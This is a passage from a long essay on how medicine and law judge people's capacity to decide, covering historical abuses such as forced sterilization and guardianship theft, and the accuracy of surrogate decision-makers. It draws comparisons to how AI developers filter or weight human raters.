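Social class also made a difference. Among the psychiatric patients, people with less education and lower-status jobs tended to score worse when they had to explain medical information in their own words, with correlations of about 0.3. *Decision-making capacity for research participation among addicted people* reports that 47% of participants with only primary education lacked capacity to consent to research, compared with 18% of those with secondary education and none of those with a degree, though the study had only 52 participants. Education may help people understand medical decisions, but a test that relies on fluent explanation could also underestimate what less educated patients know.

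None of these percentages is a rate of legal incompetence. Grisso and Appelbaum chose cut-offs that few people fell below, without deciding how much ability a treatment decision requires. They also missed some of the sickest patients, because doctors asked them not to approach people who were too disturbed.

The tests do look more like a ladder in Alzheimer's disease. In *Assessing the Competence of Patients with Alzheimer's Disease Under Different Legal Standards*, Marson and colleagues (1995) compared 15 healthy older people with 15 patients who had mild Alzheimer's disease and 14 who had a moderate form. The participants made decisions about two imaginary medical problems, and the researchers scored them under five standards:

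| Standard | Mild Alzheimer's disease | Moderate Alzheimer's disease |
|---|---|---|
| **States a choice** | Similar to healthy group | Similar to healthy group |
| **Makes the reasonable choice** | Similar to healthy group | Similar to healthy group |
| **Appreciates the consequences** | Similar to healthy group | Worse |
| **Gives rational reasons** | Worse | Worse |
| **Understands the situation and options** | Worse | Worse |

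A court that required only a stated choice would have excluded hardly any of these patients, but one that required a good understanding could have excluded many. Perhaps the ladder appears here because dementia tends to damage several abilities together, whereas a depressed person may reason well and be wrong only in believing that nothing can help her. The second row also shows a weakness of outcome tests, since patients with moderate dementia could pick the sensible treatment without understanding it.

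The choice of cut-off affects how many patients are classed as incapable, even when the test and the patients are the same. *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent* examined 37 patients who were considering a hypothetical drug trial. Cut-offs based on healthy people's scores classed 84% of them as incapable in at least one respect, compared with 62% when the cut-offs were based on experts' judgements. This suggests that some people who score below most healthy people can still make the decision.

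Assessors also disagree with each other. In *Consistency of physicians' legal standard and personal judgments of competency*, Marson and colleagues (2000) showed five experienced physicians videos of 21 people with Alzheimer's disease. Average agreement ranged from 84% on whether a patient had stated a choice to 67% on appreciation, while chance agreement would be about 50%. In an earlier study without specific legal standards, agreement had been close to chance. Clear criteria therefore help, but few doctors use structured tests. In *Standardization of criteria in MacCAT-T and MacCAT-CR*, Karneboge, von Boehn and Haberstroh (2025) report that 4% of psychiatrists do.

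### Should riskier choices require more ability?

Roth and his colleagues noticed in 1977 that doctors tend to apply a lenient test of competence to patients who accept a beneficial treatment and a strict one to patients who refuse it. For example, if a confused man with pneumonia agrees to take antibiotics, most doctors would give them to him even if he can say little about them except that they are for his chest. If he refused, the same doctors would probably want much better evidence that he understood his decision.

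The ethicist James Drane defended a version of this practice in the 1980s. He proposed a sliding scale on which a patient needs little more than awareness to agree to a safe and effective treatment, but must explain a choice that looks dangerous and irrational in terms of their own beliefs and values. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock gave the fullest argument in *Deciding for Others* (1989). They argue that an assessor can make two mistakes, letting someone come to harm through a choice they were not competent to make or overruling someone who was competent. The first mistake becomes worse as the possible harm grows, so the assessor should demand more of the patient. They accept that the same patient may therefore be competent to accept antibiotics but not to refuse them.

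Charles Culver and Bernard Gert rejected the sliding scale in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence* (1990). They thought of competence as the ability to do a particular task, and that ability does not change with the stakes. Someone who can add up a shopping bill can add up the same figures when her house depends on them. They argued that a competent person can still make a seriously irrational decision, and that a doctor who wants to overrule it should say so and defend doing so, because calling the patient incompetent conceals the real reason. On this view, the sliding scale is presented as a functional test but is actually an outcome test, since it judges the patient's decision rather than her ability to make it.

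Part of the disagreement goes away if we separate the ability a decision requires from how sure the assessor must be that the patient has it. A doctor who is 80% sure that a patient understands might reasonably accept his refusal of a sleeping pill but keep asking questions if he refuses a life-saving drug, without implying that refusing the drug makes him less able to decide.

But someone still has to decide which choices are risky. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion may believe that accepting it would endanger something more important than her life, while her doctor sees only the danger of refusing. If the doctor's view of the risk sets the threshold for competence, people with unusual values will face stricter tests than people who share the doctor's values.

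### Anorexia and pathological values

People with anorexia nervosa may starve themselves to the point of death while understanding what they are doing. In 2003 the psychiatrist Jacinta Tan and her colleagues published a study in which they interviewed ten young women with the illness and gave them a clinical version of the MacArthur tests. The women did well on the tests, but some of them cared more about being thin than about their health or even staying alive. Tan and her colleagues called such priorities *pathological values*, meaning values that come from a mental disorder, and argued that they could undermine a person's competence even when her reasoning was intact.

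A coherence filter would detect no problem with a woman who always prefers the meal with fewer calories, because her choices are perfectly consistent, like those of someone who always chose blue in the Dutch spending experiment.

Grisso and Appelbaum replied that their test of appreciation can deal with many of these cases. Someone who weighs very little and insists that she is in no danger has not applied the facts to herself. It is less clear how the test applies to a patient who says she may well die and would still rather be thin. Kim and colleagues note that scholars still disagree about whether appreciation covers such cases.

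It is hard to call a value pathological just because it came from an illness, since illness also changes people in ways that others respect. A man who has had cancer may stop caring about his career, and nobody would call that a symptom. An assessor could ask whether the patient held the value before she became ill, but a woman whose anorexia began at 13 has no adult values from before the illness to compare. An assessor could also ask whether she would abandon the value after recovering, but doctors could find that out only by treating her first.

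English judges have faced the same problem. *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice* (Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues, 2021) analysed 131 published judgements, including five about people with eating disorders, four of whom had anorexia. In those five cases, 28% of the reasons given concerned the person's ability to value or care about relevant things, compared with 4% across all the cases. One judgement described a woman's compulsion to avoid calories as "the card that trumps all others". In another case, a woman acknowledged her medical prognosis but gave it no weight, which counted in favour of her capacity because it fitted "her own values and outlook".

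Both women gave little weight to something most people would consider vital. According to Kane and colleagues, one was unable to value it, while the other had different values. But as Armstrong and Mindermann proved for AI systems, observing someone's choices is not enough to separate what they want from faults in how they pursue it. A judge also needs evidence such as how the woman talks about her wish and how it fits the rest of her life, along with assumptions about what people normally want.

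### What assessors rely on

Kane and colleagues collected every passage in which a judge or expert witness explained why someone could or could not decide, 1,416 in all. They sorted the explanations into nine kinds:

| Ability | Share of passages |
|---|---|
| **Apply information to oneself (appreciation)** | 41% |
| **Grasp information or concepts** | 20% |
| **Reason** | 15% |
| **Remember** | 14% |
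| **Imagine unfamiliar options** | 8% |
| **Value or care about relevant things** | 4% |
| **Give coherent reasons** | 4% |
| **Think before acting** | 2% |
| **Express a stable preference** | 2% |

Some passages fall into more than one category. Appreciation was by far the most common, even though the drafters of the Mental Capacity Act deliberately left the word out and Marson's physicians agreed less about appreciation than about any other ability. In 42% of the passages, nobody linked the explanation to any of the Act's criteria, so a person who loses such a case may struggle to tell which legal requirement she failed.

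The abilities closest to coherence, giving coherent reasons and expressing a stable preference, appeared in fewer than 7% of the passages. Coherent reasons were the only category that judges and experts cited more often to show that someone could decide than that they could not. These were difficult, published cases, and the judgements record the reasons people gave, which may not be what persuaded them. Still, English courts seem to seldom exclude people simply for being inconsistent.

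Stability did matter in the case of a woman who strongly opposed sterilization, then asked to have it done immediately and was upset that nobody could arrange it, then opposed it again. Kim and colleagues recommend treating this as a failure to communicate a choice, since the assessor cannot tell which choice is the real one. They also say the assessor should always look further, in case another difficulty explains the changes. A coherence filter normally measures the inconsistency without looking for its cause.

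### Whose choices get questioned

Patients are tested for competence only if somebody doubts it, and according to Grisso and Appelbaum, doctors mostly do so when patients refuse what they recommend. Only about 7% of psychiatric inpatients refuse treatment, but at least 23% to 52% of the patients with schizophrenia in the MacArthur study may have had serious difficulty deciding, depending on how many tests they had to pass. Most impaired patients therefore agree to treatment and are never assessed. Although the law rejects judging competence by what a patient chooses, that choice still helps determine whose decision-making abilities are tested.

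Race may also affect whose capacity doctors question. In *Racial Disparities in Psychiatric Decisional Capacity Consultations* (2023), Garrett and colleagues compared patients whose doctors requested a capacity assessment with the overall hospital population. Smith and colleagues report that Black patients were over-represented in the requests, but the assessors' findings did not differ by race.

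When doctors request capacity assessments more often for one group, more of its patients can lose the right to decide, even if assessors find incapacity at the same rate in every group. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 Black patients and 1,000 white patients, and doctors request assessments for 40 of the Black patients and 20 of the white ones. If the assessors find that half of those assessed in each group lack capacity, 20 Black patients and 10 white patients lose the right to decide. An audit of the assessments alone would find no disparity. Another 20 Black patients and 10 white patients will have had to prove their capacity unnecessarily, which Garrett and colleagues fear may cause distress and distrust.

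The study does not establish that the doctors were biased. If they had questioned Black patients' competence on weaker grounds, we might expect assessors to find more of those patients competent, but they did not. Black patients in that hospital may have been sicker, or the assessors may have shared the doctors' bias. Comparing patients with similar symptoms would help separate these explanations.

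### The same tests in AI training

Some training methods resemble a status test. When a model predicts a rater's rationality from demographic characteristics, its estimate depends partly on the group she belongs to. Unlike with a medical diagnosis, there may be no evidence that the characteristic affects her ability to do the task.

Scoring raters by their agreement with others is an outcome test in which the majority, instead of a doctor, judges the answers. This is reasonable for questions of fact, such as whether a sum is correct. For questions of value, it does what the Mental Capacity Act forbids, because unusual answers alone are enough to lower a rater's weight.

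Checking whether a rater repeats her answers is closer to a functional test, but it measures the stability of her choices, which is a very small part of what doctors look for. It shows almost nothing about whether she understood the question or saw how it applied to her. A fuller test would require her to explain what the question meant and what would follow from each answer. The written explanations in Community Alignment came closer to this, although they also tested raters' English.

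A developer might also want a sliding threshold that requires more consistency from people who call a dangerous request harmless than from people who call it harmful. The lenient raters in PluriHarms were already less consistent on average, so a stricter standard for them would remove even more.

Automatic filters have one advantage over hospitals, because they can apply the same check to every rater, not just those who arouse suspicion. This advantage disappears if staff choose whose work to audit, particularly if they start with the people whose answers surprised them.

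## What was done to people judged unable to choose?

Over the past century, officials have used findings of incapacity to sterilize people, take control of their money and remove them from the electoral roll. Some acted under laws with no safeguards. But one of the most notorious decisions followed a formal hearing for a woman who had a guardian and a lawyer, and three courts upheld it.

### Carrie Buck

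In 1924 Carrie Buck was 18 and lived in the Virginia Colony for Epileptics and Feebleminded, a state institution. Its superintendent, Albert Priddy, chose her to test a new law that let him sterilize inmates with supposedly hereditary mental defects. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the superintendent had to petition his own institution's board, which held a hearing after the patient and her guardian were notified. Either side could then appeal to the courts. The justices found that this procedure protected patients' rights and approved the operation by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough", meaning Buck, her mother and her baby.

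*Three Generations, No Imbeciles*, by the historian Paul Lombardo (1985), uses private letters and the Colony's minutes to show that Buck's lawyer, Irving Whitehead, meant to lose. Whitehead was a former director of the Colony and had approved Priddy's earlier requests to sterilize patients. He was also a boyhood friend of the opposing lawyer. After Virginia's highest court ruled against Buck, the two lawyers went together to the Colony's board and told it the case was in "admirable shape" for the Supreme Court. The state paid Buck's guardian to represent patients, sometimes 25 at once, at these hearings.

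Whitehead called no witnesses. He could have produced Buck's school records, which showed normal progress and a teacher's comment of "very good". Of the 11 people who testified for the other side, seven had never met her or would not give an opinion on her mental condition. Priddy put her mental age at nine, which made her a "moron" on the scale then in use, one grade above "imbecile", the word Holmes used in his opinion. The evidence against Buck's daughter was a remark that the baby seemed "not quite normal" at seven months old. The girl later made her school's honor roll, and died at eight.

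Lombardo thinks Buck was really judged on having a baby and no husband. Near the end of her life, Buck told him that her foster mother's nephew had raped her. Her foster parents had her committed while she was pregnant, and Priddy treated the pregnancy as proof of her deficiency. When Priddy's lawyer asked Buck at the board's hearing if she had anything to say, she answered, "it is up to my people", apparently believing that they were on her side.

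The Colony gained a good deal from the ruling, because it was overcrowded and the governor wanted to save money. Once it had sterilized a woman, it could send her out as a cheap domestic servant and still recall her if anyone complained about her behaviour. Priddy had sterilized patients for years without clear legal authority, and a lawsuit over this had embarrassed him. He died before the ruling, but his successor operated on Buck in October 1927 and soon had so many patients to sterilize that he asked for money to pay a surgeon.

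### Sixty thousand operations

Virginia sterilized more than 8,300 people under this law. *Victims of eugenic sterilisation in Utah* (Tabery, Novak and colleagues, 2023) puts the national total at over 60,000 people in 32 states. These states' *eugenic* laws were meant to improve the population by controlling who had children. California accounted for about 20,000 of the operations, according to researchers writing in Smithsonian Magazine.

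The usual label was "feebleminded". *Racialization and Reproduction*, a study of Asian immigrants in California's sterilization programme, says doctors typically based the label on a mental test but used it for people who seemed unable to work or to behave conventionally. Dartmouth's *Eugenic States*, an archive compiled by historians, also lists poverty and lack of schooling as criteria. Data published by NHGRI (2021), the US government's genome research institute, show that between 1919 and 1952 Latina patients in California institutions were 59% more likely to be sterilized than other female patients, and Latino patients were 23% more likely than other male patients.

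Utah's sterilization law originally applied to people who would probably pass on a hereditary defect. When genetics no longer supported this reasoning, legislators kept the programme and in 1961 changed the test to whether someone was likely to be a fit parent. Utah sterilized at least 830 people between 1925 and the 1970s, according to Tabery and colleagues, and at least 249 of them were under 20. Patients had a right to notice, a hearing and an appeal, but someone else could sign the consent form. Some had to accept the operation before they could leave the institution. In about 1973, a teenage boy who wanted children objected violently when he learned that staff had scheduled him for surgery. He eventually gave up because he could see no way to stop it.

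That same year, surgeons in Alabama sterilized two Black sisters with mental disabilities, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, who were 12 and 14. Their mother, who could not read, signed an "X" on a form she thought was for birth control injections, according to *Relf v. Weinberger* (2021), an account by the Southern Poverty Law Center, which sued for the family. A third sister, Katie, escaped the operation by locking herself in her room.

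*Relf v. Weinberger* (1974), an opinion from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, also describes pressure on women whom nobody had judged incompetent. One doctor refused to treat a woman during childbirth unless she agreed to be sterilized afterwards, and others threatened to have patients' welfare benefits withdrawn. Federal programmes were then paying for 100,000 to 150,000 sterilizations of poor people a year. That figure includes people who wanted the operation, and the court did not know how many had been coerced, though writers sometimes quote it as a count of forced operations. Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Eugenics in Alabama* says that doctors in the state sterilized poor women and women of color to reduce welfare spending.

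New federal rules would have let a "representative" request sterilization for someone judged mentally incompetent, if a committee and a court approved. The judge rejected this because nobody else's consent can make an operation voluntary for the patient. He barred the use of federal family planning money to sterilize anyone legally unable to consent. This protected girls like the Relfs, but a woman with that legal status who wanted the operation could not get it through these programmes. Who Built America?'s *Welfare Activists Win Sterilization Case* reports that the government took four more years to issue revised guidelines.

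Alabama's sterilization law did not provide for notice or a hearing, which was one reason a federal district court struck it down in *Wyatt v. Aderholt* (1973). Virginia's law provided for both, but Carrie Buck was sterilized anyway. These safeguards protect a person only if at least one of the people administering them is willing to refuse to approve a sterilization.

### Japan's Eugenic Protection Act

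Between 1948 and 1996, Japanese law allowed doctors to sterilize people to prevent the birth of "inferior descendants". There were two main routes. For people with certain mental illnesses, disabilities and hereditary diseases, a doctor applied to a prefectural board, which could approve the operation against the person's wishes. For some other conditions, the person had to consent. The law excluded minors and people with mental illness or intellectual disabilities from this second route, so everyone on it was supposedly able to decide.

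The Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgments of the Supreme Court* (2024) describes the case of a deaf woman, identified as P. In 1960, the day after her pregnancy was discovered, her mother took her to a hospital, where doctors performed an abortion and sterilized her. They counted her mother's consent as both hers and her husband's. A deaf man, Q, was sterilized in the same way in 1968, and in neither case did anyone have to find the person incapable of choosing.

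In 1953 Japan's health ministry told prefectures that they could use physical restraint, anaesthetics or deception to carry out a sterilization that a board had approved, if this was truly unavoidable. In 1954 and 1957 it complained that the number of operations was below target. Doctors sterilized about 25,000 people in total. The government classes about 16,500 of these operations as forced and says that the other 8,500 people consented, according to CathNews' *Japan's top court rules eugenics law unconstitutional* (2024). The judges refused to treat the second group differently. They pointed out that nothing in the law ensured that consent was free, and that hardly anyone would volunteer to be sterilized on the grounds that their children would be inferior.

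For two decades after repeal, the government maintained that the operations had been legal and that it owed no compensation. When survivors sued, it argued that their claims had expired after 20 years. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in July 2024, partly because it was unreasonable to expect people in their position to have challenged the law earlier. P and Q had both died during the case. Japan now pays 15 million yen to each person who had the surgery. *旧優生保護法の補償審査、第20回部会で49件中23件を認定* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the government had approved 2,061 claims by the end of September 2026. Some of these came from people other than those sterilized, so the payments have reached fewer than one in twelve of the 25,000.

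### Guardians for the Osage

Oil under their land made the Osage, a Native American nation in Oklahoma, among the richest people in the world per head in the 1920s. Under a 1921 Act of Congress, adults with less than half Native ancestry could sell their land freely. Those with half or more remained restricted unless they obtained a "certificate of competency", and the government limited how much of their own income it paid them each quarter.

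County courts could also declare an Osage adult incompetent and appoint a guardian. In *Killers of the Flower Moon* (2017), the journalist David Grann writes that courts almost always appointed guardians for people of full Osage ancestry and rarely for those of mixed ancestry. One veteran of the First World War complained that he had fought in France for his country and still could not sign his own checks. The court could easily have tested whether he understood money, but it based its decision on his ancestry.

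The guardians were mostly prominent white residents, and wards could not spend money without their approval. Some guardians sold goods to their wards at inflated prices or took the money outright. Grann cites a government estimate that guardians had stolen at least $8 million by 1925. When the federal government charged about two dozen of them with corruption, all settled out of court and escaped punishment. A ward could ask the court to restore her competence, but it might take years. Mollie Burkhart, whose husband had taken part in a plot to murder her relatives for their oil money, did not regain control of her affairs until 1931, when she was in her forties.

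### Losing the vote

Alajos Kiss, a Hungarian man with manic depression, came under partial guardianship in 2005. The judge thought he looked after himself adequately but worried that he sometimes wasted money and was aggressive. Hungary's constitution barred everyone under guardianship from voting, and in 2006 Kiss found his name missing from the electoral register. He complained to the electoral office and then to a court, but neither could help him because the exclusion was automatic.

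In *Alajos Kiss v. Hungary* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Hungary had violated Kiss's right to vote. The court objected to taking the vote from a whole group without having a judge consider each person. Nobody had profited from Kiss's exclusion as the guardians of Osage people had from guardianship. A rule can exclude people for decades without benefiting anyone, just because nobody with influence has a reason to change it.

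Later rulings gave people under guardianship less protection. In *Strøbye and Rosenlind v. Denmark* (2021), the same court accepted that two men could lose their vote in national elections, partly because Danish judges had assessed each man individually and the rule affected few people. However, those judges had assessed whether the men could manage their affairs, not whether they could vote. In *Caamaño Valle v. Spain* (2021), the court upheld the exclusion of a young woman with an intellectual disability after a judge found that others could easily influence her. By then Spain had changed its law and given the vote back to about 100,000 people. The court did rule against another automatic ban in *Anatoliy Marinov v. Bulgaria* (2022).

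In *Bujdosó v. Hungary* (2013), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities held that taking away someone's vote because of a disability is discrimination, even after an individual assessment. The argument is that no country tests whether its other citizens are well informed or easily led, and many would fail such a test.

### Guardianship in the United States

In 2013, a private guardian named April Parks arrived at the home of Rudy and Rennie North, a retired couple in Las Vegas, and told them they had to leave. Rachel Aviv described their case in *How the Elderly Lose Their Rights* (2017). Parks had obtained an emergency court order using short letters from a doctor and a physician's assistant. The Norths did not know this was happening, so they could not contest the judgement beforehand. Parks moved them to a care facility, sold their belongings and billed them for her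 time. She later pleaded guilty to charges that included exploitation and theft, and in 2019 a judge sentenced her to 16 to 40 years in prison.

Nobody knows how common such abuse is. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, examined 20 closed cases for *Guardianships* (2010) and found that guardians had improperly taken $5.4 million from 158 people. Its staff also used two false identities to apply to become guardians in four states. One identity had bad credit and the other had a dead person's Social Security number, but no state turned them down. In *Elder Abuse* (2016), the office still could not estimate the extent of abuse because courts kept poor records.

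In 2017, Nevada responded to the scandal by giving adults who face guardianship a right to a lawyer and setting up an office to investigate guardians. Reform elsewhere is uneven, and guardianship can still affect more than money. BioEdge's *Forced sterilization is legal in 30+ US states* (2025) summarizes a National Women's Law Center report that found 31 states and Washington, D.C., have laws allowing forced sterilization. About half of these laws allow it only for people under guardianship.

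### What the cases have in common

*People were judged by their status instead of their ability.* Osage ancestry, deafness and unmarried motherhood do not show whether someone can make a decision. Even when people were tested, as Carrie Buck was for mental age, the test did not measure the ability to decide whether to have children. Unequal treatment alone does not prove that status decided the outcome. In England in 2023–24, hospitals detained 242.3 of every 100,000 Black people under mental health law, compared with 68.4 of every 100,000 white people, according to Heyes, Brodrick and colleagues (2025), in *A co-produced review of the experiences of Black male detention*. Those figures count detentions, not findings of incapacity, and differences in illness, poverty and access to earlier treatment may explain part of the gap.

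In most of these cases officials overrode people's objections, but Soviet psychiatrists went further and treated dissent as a symptom. General Pyotr Grigorenko campaigned for human rights. A panel in Tashkent found him sane, but doctors in Moscow overruled it and diagnosed him with paranoia involving "reformist ideas". They ​counted his persistence as evidence, so defending his opinions made him look sicker. He spent years in psychiatric hospitals. After he emigrated, American psychiatrists examined him and found no mental illness.

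*Assessors had an interest in the outcome.* Priddy petitioned the board that ran his institution, and April Parks asked a court for clients who would have to pay her. Some interests were not financial. Japanese prefectures had targets to meet, and Carrie Buck's foster parents wanted to avoid embarrassment.

Most of the people in this history had surgery that could not be reversed. Guardianship can legally be ended, but a ward who wants to end it may need a lawyer while her guardian controls her money, and she may have to pay the guardian's legal costs as well. She also has to prove that she can manage her own life, even though a court has stopped her from doing so.

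### When nobody intervened

Leaving people alone can also be disastrous. Steven Hoskin, a man with a severe learning disability, lived by himself in Cornwall, England. In 2005 he told the council he no longer wanted its weekly visits, and the council closed his case. People who had pretended to be his friends took over his home and his money, tortured him, and in 2006 forced him off a railway viaduct to his death. Margaret Flynn, who led the official inquiry, criticized the council for accepting his choice without finding out why he had made it. Police, health workers and others had missed dozens of chances to notice he was in danger.

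In 1928, a teenage girl in Utah told a local religious leader that a relative had repeatedly raped her. He did not believe her. She went to the state hospital, where doctors called her a "moron" and sterilized her. The religious leader later acknowledged that another relative had probably been selling her for sex. She badly needed someone to protect her from her family, and that did not require sterilizing her.

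Hoskin might have lived if someone had kept visiting and asked who else was in his flat, and no one would have had to declare him incapable to do that. In other cases it is harder to avoid overruling someone. If a man with advanced dementia keeps giving his savings to a fraudster he believes is his son, a friendly conversation may not stop him.

### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

A rater who loses influence over a chatbot loses much less than someone who is sterilized or who loses control of her savings or her right to vote. Other raters with similar views may also remain in the pool, whereas nobody could have a child on Carrie Buck's behalf. But the reasons for excluding someone are usually weaker in AI too. The strongest argument for overruling people in medicine and law is that it may save them from serious harm. Hoskin died because people failed to step in. Keeping one careless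 rater usually just makes a developer's data slightly noisier, so this argument does little to justify filtering.

The reasoning can still be similar. Some training methods judge raters partly by their demographic group, and others treat dissent as a sign of unreliability, much as Grigorenko's doctors treated it as a sign of illness. Developers also stand to benefit from filtering, since cleaner data can speed up training and improve benchmark scores. Their motive is much more respectable than an Osage guardian's, but it gives them little reason to look for people the filter wrongly excluded.

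Automated filters can also be harder to resist. The Colony's board approved 18 sterilizations at a single meeting in 1924. An algorithm can assign weights to thousands of raters in less time, usually without their knowledge. Katie Relf knew what was about to happen and could lock her door, but a rater cannot appeal a weight she has never seen. A chatbot user who shares the rater's views is even less likely to learn why the system seldom reflects them.

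Unlike surgery, a filter is easy to undo if the developer keeps the original ratings, because the model can be retrained with the ratings weighted differently. But Fleisig and colleagues found that many dataset creators do not keep the answers they reject, so nobody can check whether some of the supposed spammers were honest people who disagreed.

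## How well can someone else work out what a person would have chosen?

In experiments, relatives correctly predict about two-thirds of a patient's treatment choices, which is often no better than assuming the patient wants what most people want. They are especially bad at predicting unusual wishes. Doctors and courts still depend on such predictions because someone has to decide for patients who cannot.

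According to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, many Western countries have similar rules for making decisions for patients who can no longer decide for themselves. If the patient left instructions for this situation, called an advance directive, her doctors should follow them. Otherwise a surrogate, usually a close relative, makes a substituted judgement, choosing what she would have chosen. If nobody knows enough about her wishes, the surrogate decides by best interests, choosing whatever would be best for her.

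Suppose a farmer has always said he would rather die at home than go into hospital, and he is now delirious with pneumonia. Hospital treatment would probably give him several more good years. His daughter might send him there if she decides by his best interests, but would keep him at home if she makes a substituted judgement. The two standards often agree, because what people want is usually good evidence of what is good for them.

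*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into a factual question (what would the patient have decided?) and a moral claim (other people should act on the answer). Extrapolated volition has the same two parts. For some people, the factual question may have no answer.

### A man who had never been able to choose

Courts have used substituted judgement to take something from a person who could not choose and give it to someone else. Liacos (1977), writing for the highest court in Massachusetts in *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz*, traces the doctrine to an English case of 1816. That court approved a gift from the estate of a man it classed as a lunatic to somebody he had no duty to support. In 1969 a Kentucky court used the doctrine to let surgeons take a kidney from a man who could not consent and give it to his brother. It reasoned that both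 brothers would benefit, so the man would have agreed.

Joseph Saikewicz was 67 and had lived in state institutions since 1923. He had a severe intellectual disability, communicated by gestures and grunts, and could not tell doctors whether he was in pain. In April 1976 they found that he had leukaemia. Chemotherapy offered a 30–40% chance of remission, which would probably last between two and 13 months. It would also make him very sick, and staff would probably have to tie him down to give him the drugs. Without it he would die within weeks or months, probably painlessly. Most people who can choose in this situation choose chemotherapy.

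The guardian appointed for the case recommended not treating Saikewicz because that would be in his "best interests". The court approved the same outcome but described it as the choice Saikewicz himself would have made. It looked for the decision that "would be made by the incompetent person, if that person were competent", taking his present and future incompetence into account.

The person this test describes is hard to imagine. A competent Saikewicz would understand why the needles hurt and what he might gain, so he might choose chemotherapy, as most people do. To get a different answer, the court had to put his disability back and ask what a competent man would choose for someone who would be frightened, sick and restrained without knowing why. That man might well refuse, but his reasons would all be facts about how the treatment would feel to Saikewicz, and none would come from a belief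 or value that Saikewicz ever held. A judge deciding by best interests would weigh the same facts.

Liacos recognized part of this difficulty. He contrasted Saikewicz with Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman with severe brain damage whose father could draw on years of affection to judge what she would have wanted. Nobody knew Saikewicz in that way, and his two sisters did not want to be involved. The court kept the test anyway, for the sake of equality. Competent people may refuse painful treatment, and the court thought a disabled man should not have to undergo it just because he could not refuse. It also held that what most people choose could not settle what one individual would want. These are good reasons to let someone refuse on his behalf, but they do not require anyone to claim that he would have refused.

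Courts can also use that claim to approve treatment that the actual person would fight. *Matter of McKnight*, a later Massachusetts opinion, describes a 1987 settlement that let courts use substituted judgement to authorize "aversive procedures" on disabled clients of a private institute. According to the law review article *Tipping the Scales*, one device used there gave electric shocks to the skin for up to two seconds. If a client struggled whenever staff attached it, that would be clear evidence of what he wanted, but a judge could still set that evidence aside by finding that a competent version of him would agree to the treatment.

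Massachusetts law still uses this test for some treatments. *Section 5-306A* requires a judge to find that the person would consent if not incapacitated. The person normally has to attend the hearing, which at least gives the judge a chance to see how the person actually reacts. The court must review its order at least once a year.

### How often surrogates are right

Because an unconscious patient can't say whether a surrogate guessed correctly, researchers usually describe hypothetical illnesses to people who can still decide, ask which treatments they would want, and separately ask their surrogates to predict the answers. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) summarize their 2006 systematic review of 16 such studies. The review covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 predictions, of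 which about 68% were correct. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and physicians did worse than either.

*Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports from the same review that surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment choices 79% of the time for the patient's current health, but only 58% of the time for dementia. So they did worst with a condition that makes patients very likely to need a surrogate.

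A high score can also hide a failure to recognize anyone unusual. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs considered treatment for a stroke. The standard treatment was a drug that dissolves clots. The published counts make it possible to compare the surrogates with a rule that gives everyone the more popular option:

| Choice | Surrogates correct | Popular option correct | Patients with the less popular preference | Of those, how many surrogates identified |
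|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Drug or no treatment** | 96% | 97.5% | 5 | 1 |
| **Drug or a procedure to remove the clot** | 87% | 90.5% | 19 | 2 |
| **Drug or a place in a standard clinical trial** | 74% | 78.5% | 43 | 9 |

The simple rule does slightly better each time, although it is wrong about every patient with an unusual preference. The surrogates recognized 12 of 67 such preferences. Some of the 67 may have been unstable answers that the patients would have changed a week later, and no surrogate could have predicted those answers.

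*I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem among couples in Switzerland. It compared what 667 people over 50 thought their partners wanted with what the partners said. About 95% of the sample would refuse life-prolonging treatment if they were unlikely to regain the ability to decide, but only 81% correctly said what their partner would want, and about one in ten did not know. 42% could not say whether the place of death mattered to their partner. Yet more than 80% believed they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Those who felt confident got more answers right but still made many mistakes.

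Meier and colleagues suggest that some patients confuse their surrogates by expressing inconsistent preferences, such as wanting resuscitation but rejecting life-prolonging treatment. But they asked about resuscitation in the person's current health, and about life-prolonging treatment in an illness with little hope of recovery. Someone can sensibly want resuscitation in their current health and refuse it if they become that ill.

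The evidence is mixed on whether discussing a patient's wishes makes surrogates more accurate. A review by Shalowitz and colleagues found no improvement. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 300 pairs in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes in detail were more accurate. A vague conversation about "not wanting to be a vegetable" may give a surrogate confidence without much information.

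### Which way the errors go

Surrogates often project their own wishes onto the patient, according to earlier research that Meier and colleagues cite. A husband who would want every possible treatment assumes that his wife would too. This works reasonably well in families whose members want similar things, but badly for a religious woman whose children are atheists, or for anyone else whose values differ from those of the people around them.

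Surrogates can also choose something other than what they predict the patient would have chosen. *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* reports that people expect others to take about the same risks as themselves, but take fewer risks when choosing for them. Whatever the illness, surrogates tend to favour the option most likely to keep the patient alive. Their caution is therefore more likely to go against the wishes of a patient who would have refused treatment than those of one who would have accepted it. It may be kind, but it departs from substituted judgement. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study, mostly of white, educated American women, in which 78% of surrogates thought more about the patient's well-being than about the patient's preferences.

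Surrogates may understand people with cognitive impairments less well than other patients. Clayton and colleagues reviewed a study by Chau and colleagues (2010) in which surrogates correctly predicted preferences about residential care for 62.5% of patients with cognitive impairment and 79.5% of those without. In another study in the review, Whitlatch and colleagues (2009) found that family members usually knew which values mattered to a relative with cognitive impairment but underestimated how much the relative cared about 16 of the 24 values in the questionnaire.

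### Earlier values and present wishes

Sometimes the surrogate knows exactly what the patient would have said, but it is unclear whether that should still count. For example, a woman who was a vegetarian on principle for 50 years might develop dementia and happily reach for her neighbour's sausages at lunch. Her son could be certain that her earlier self would have been appalled.

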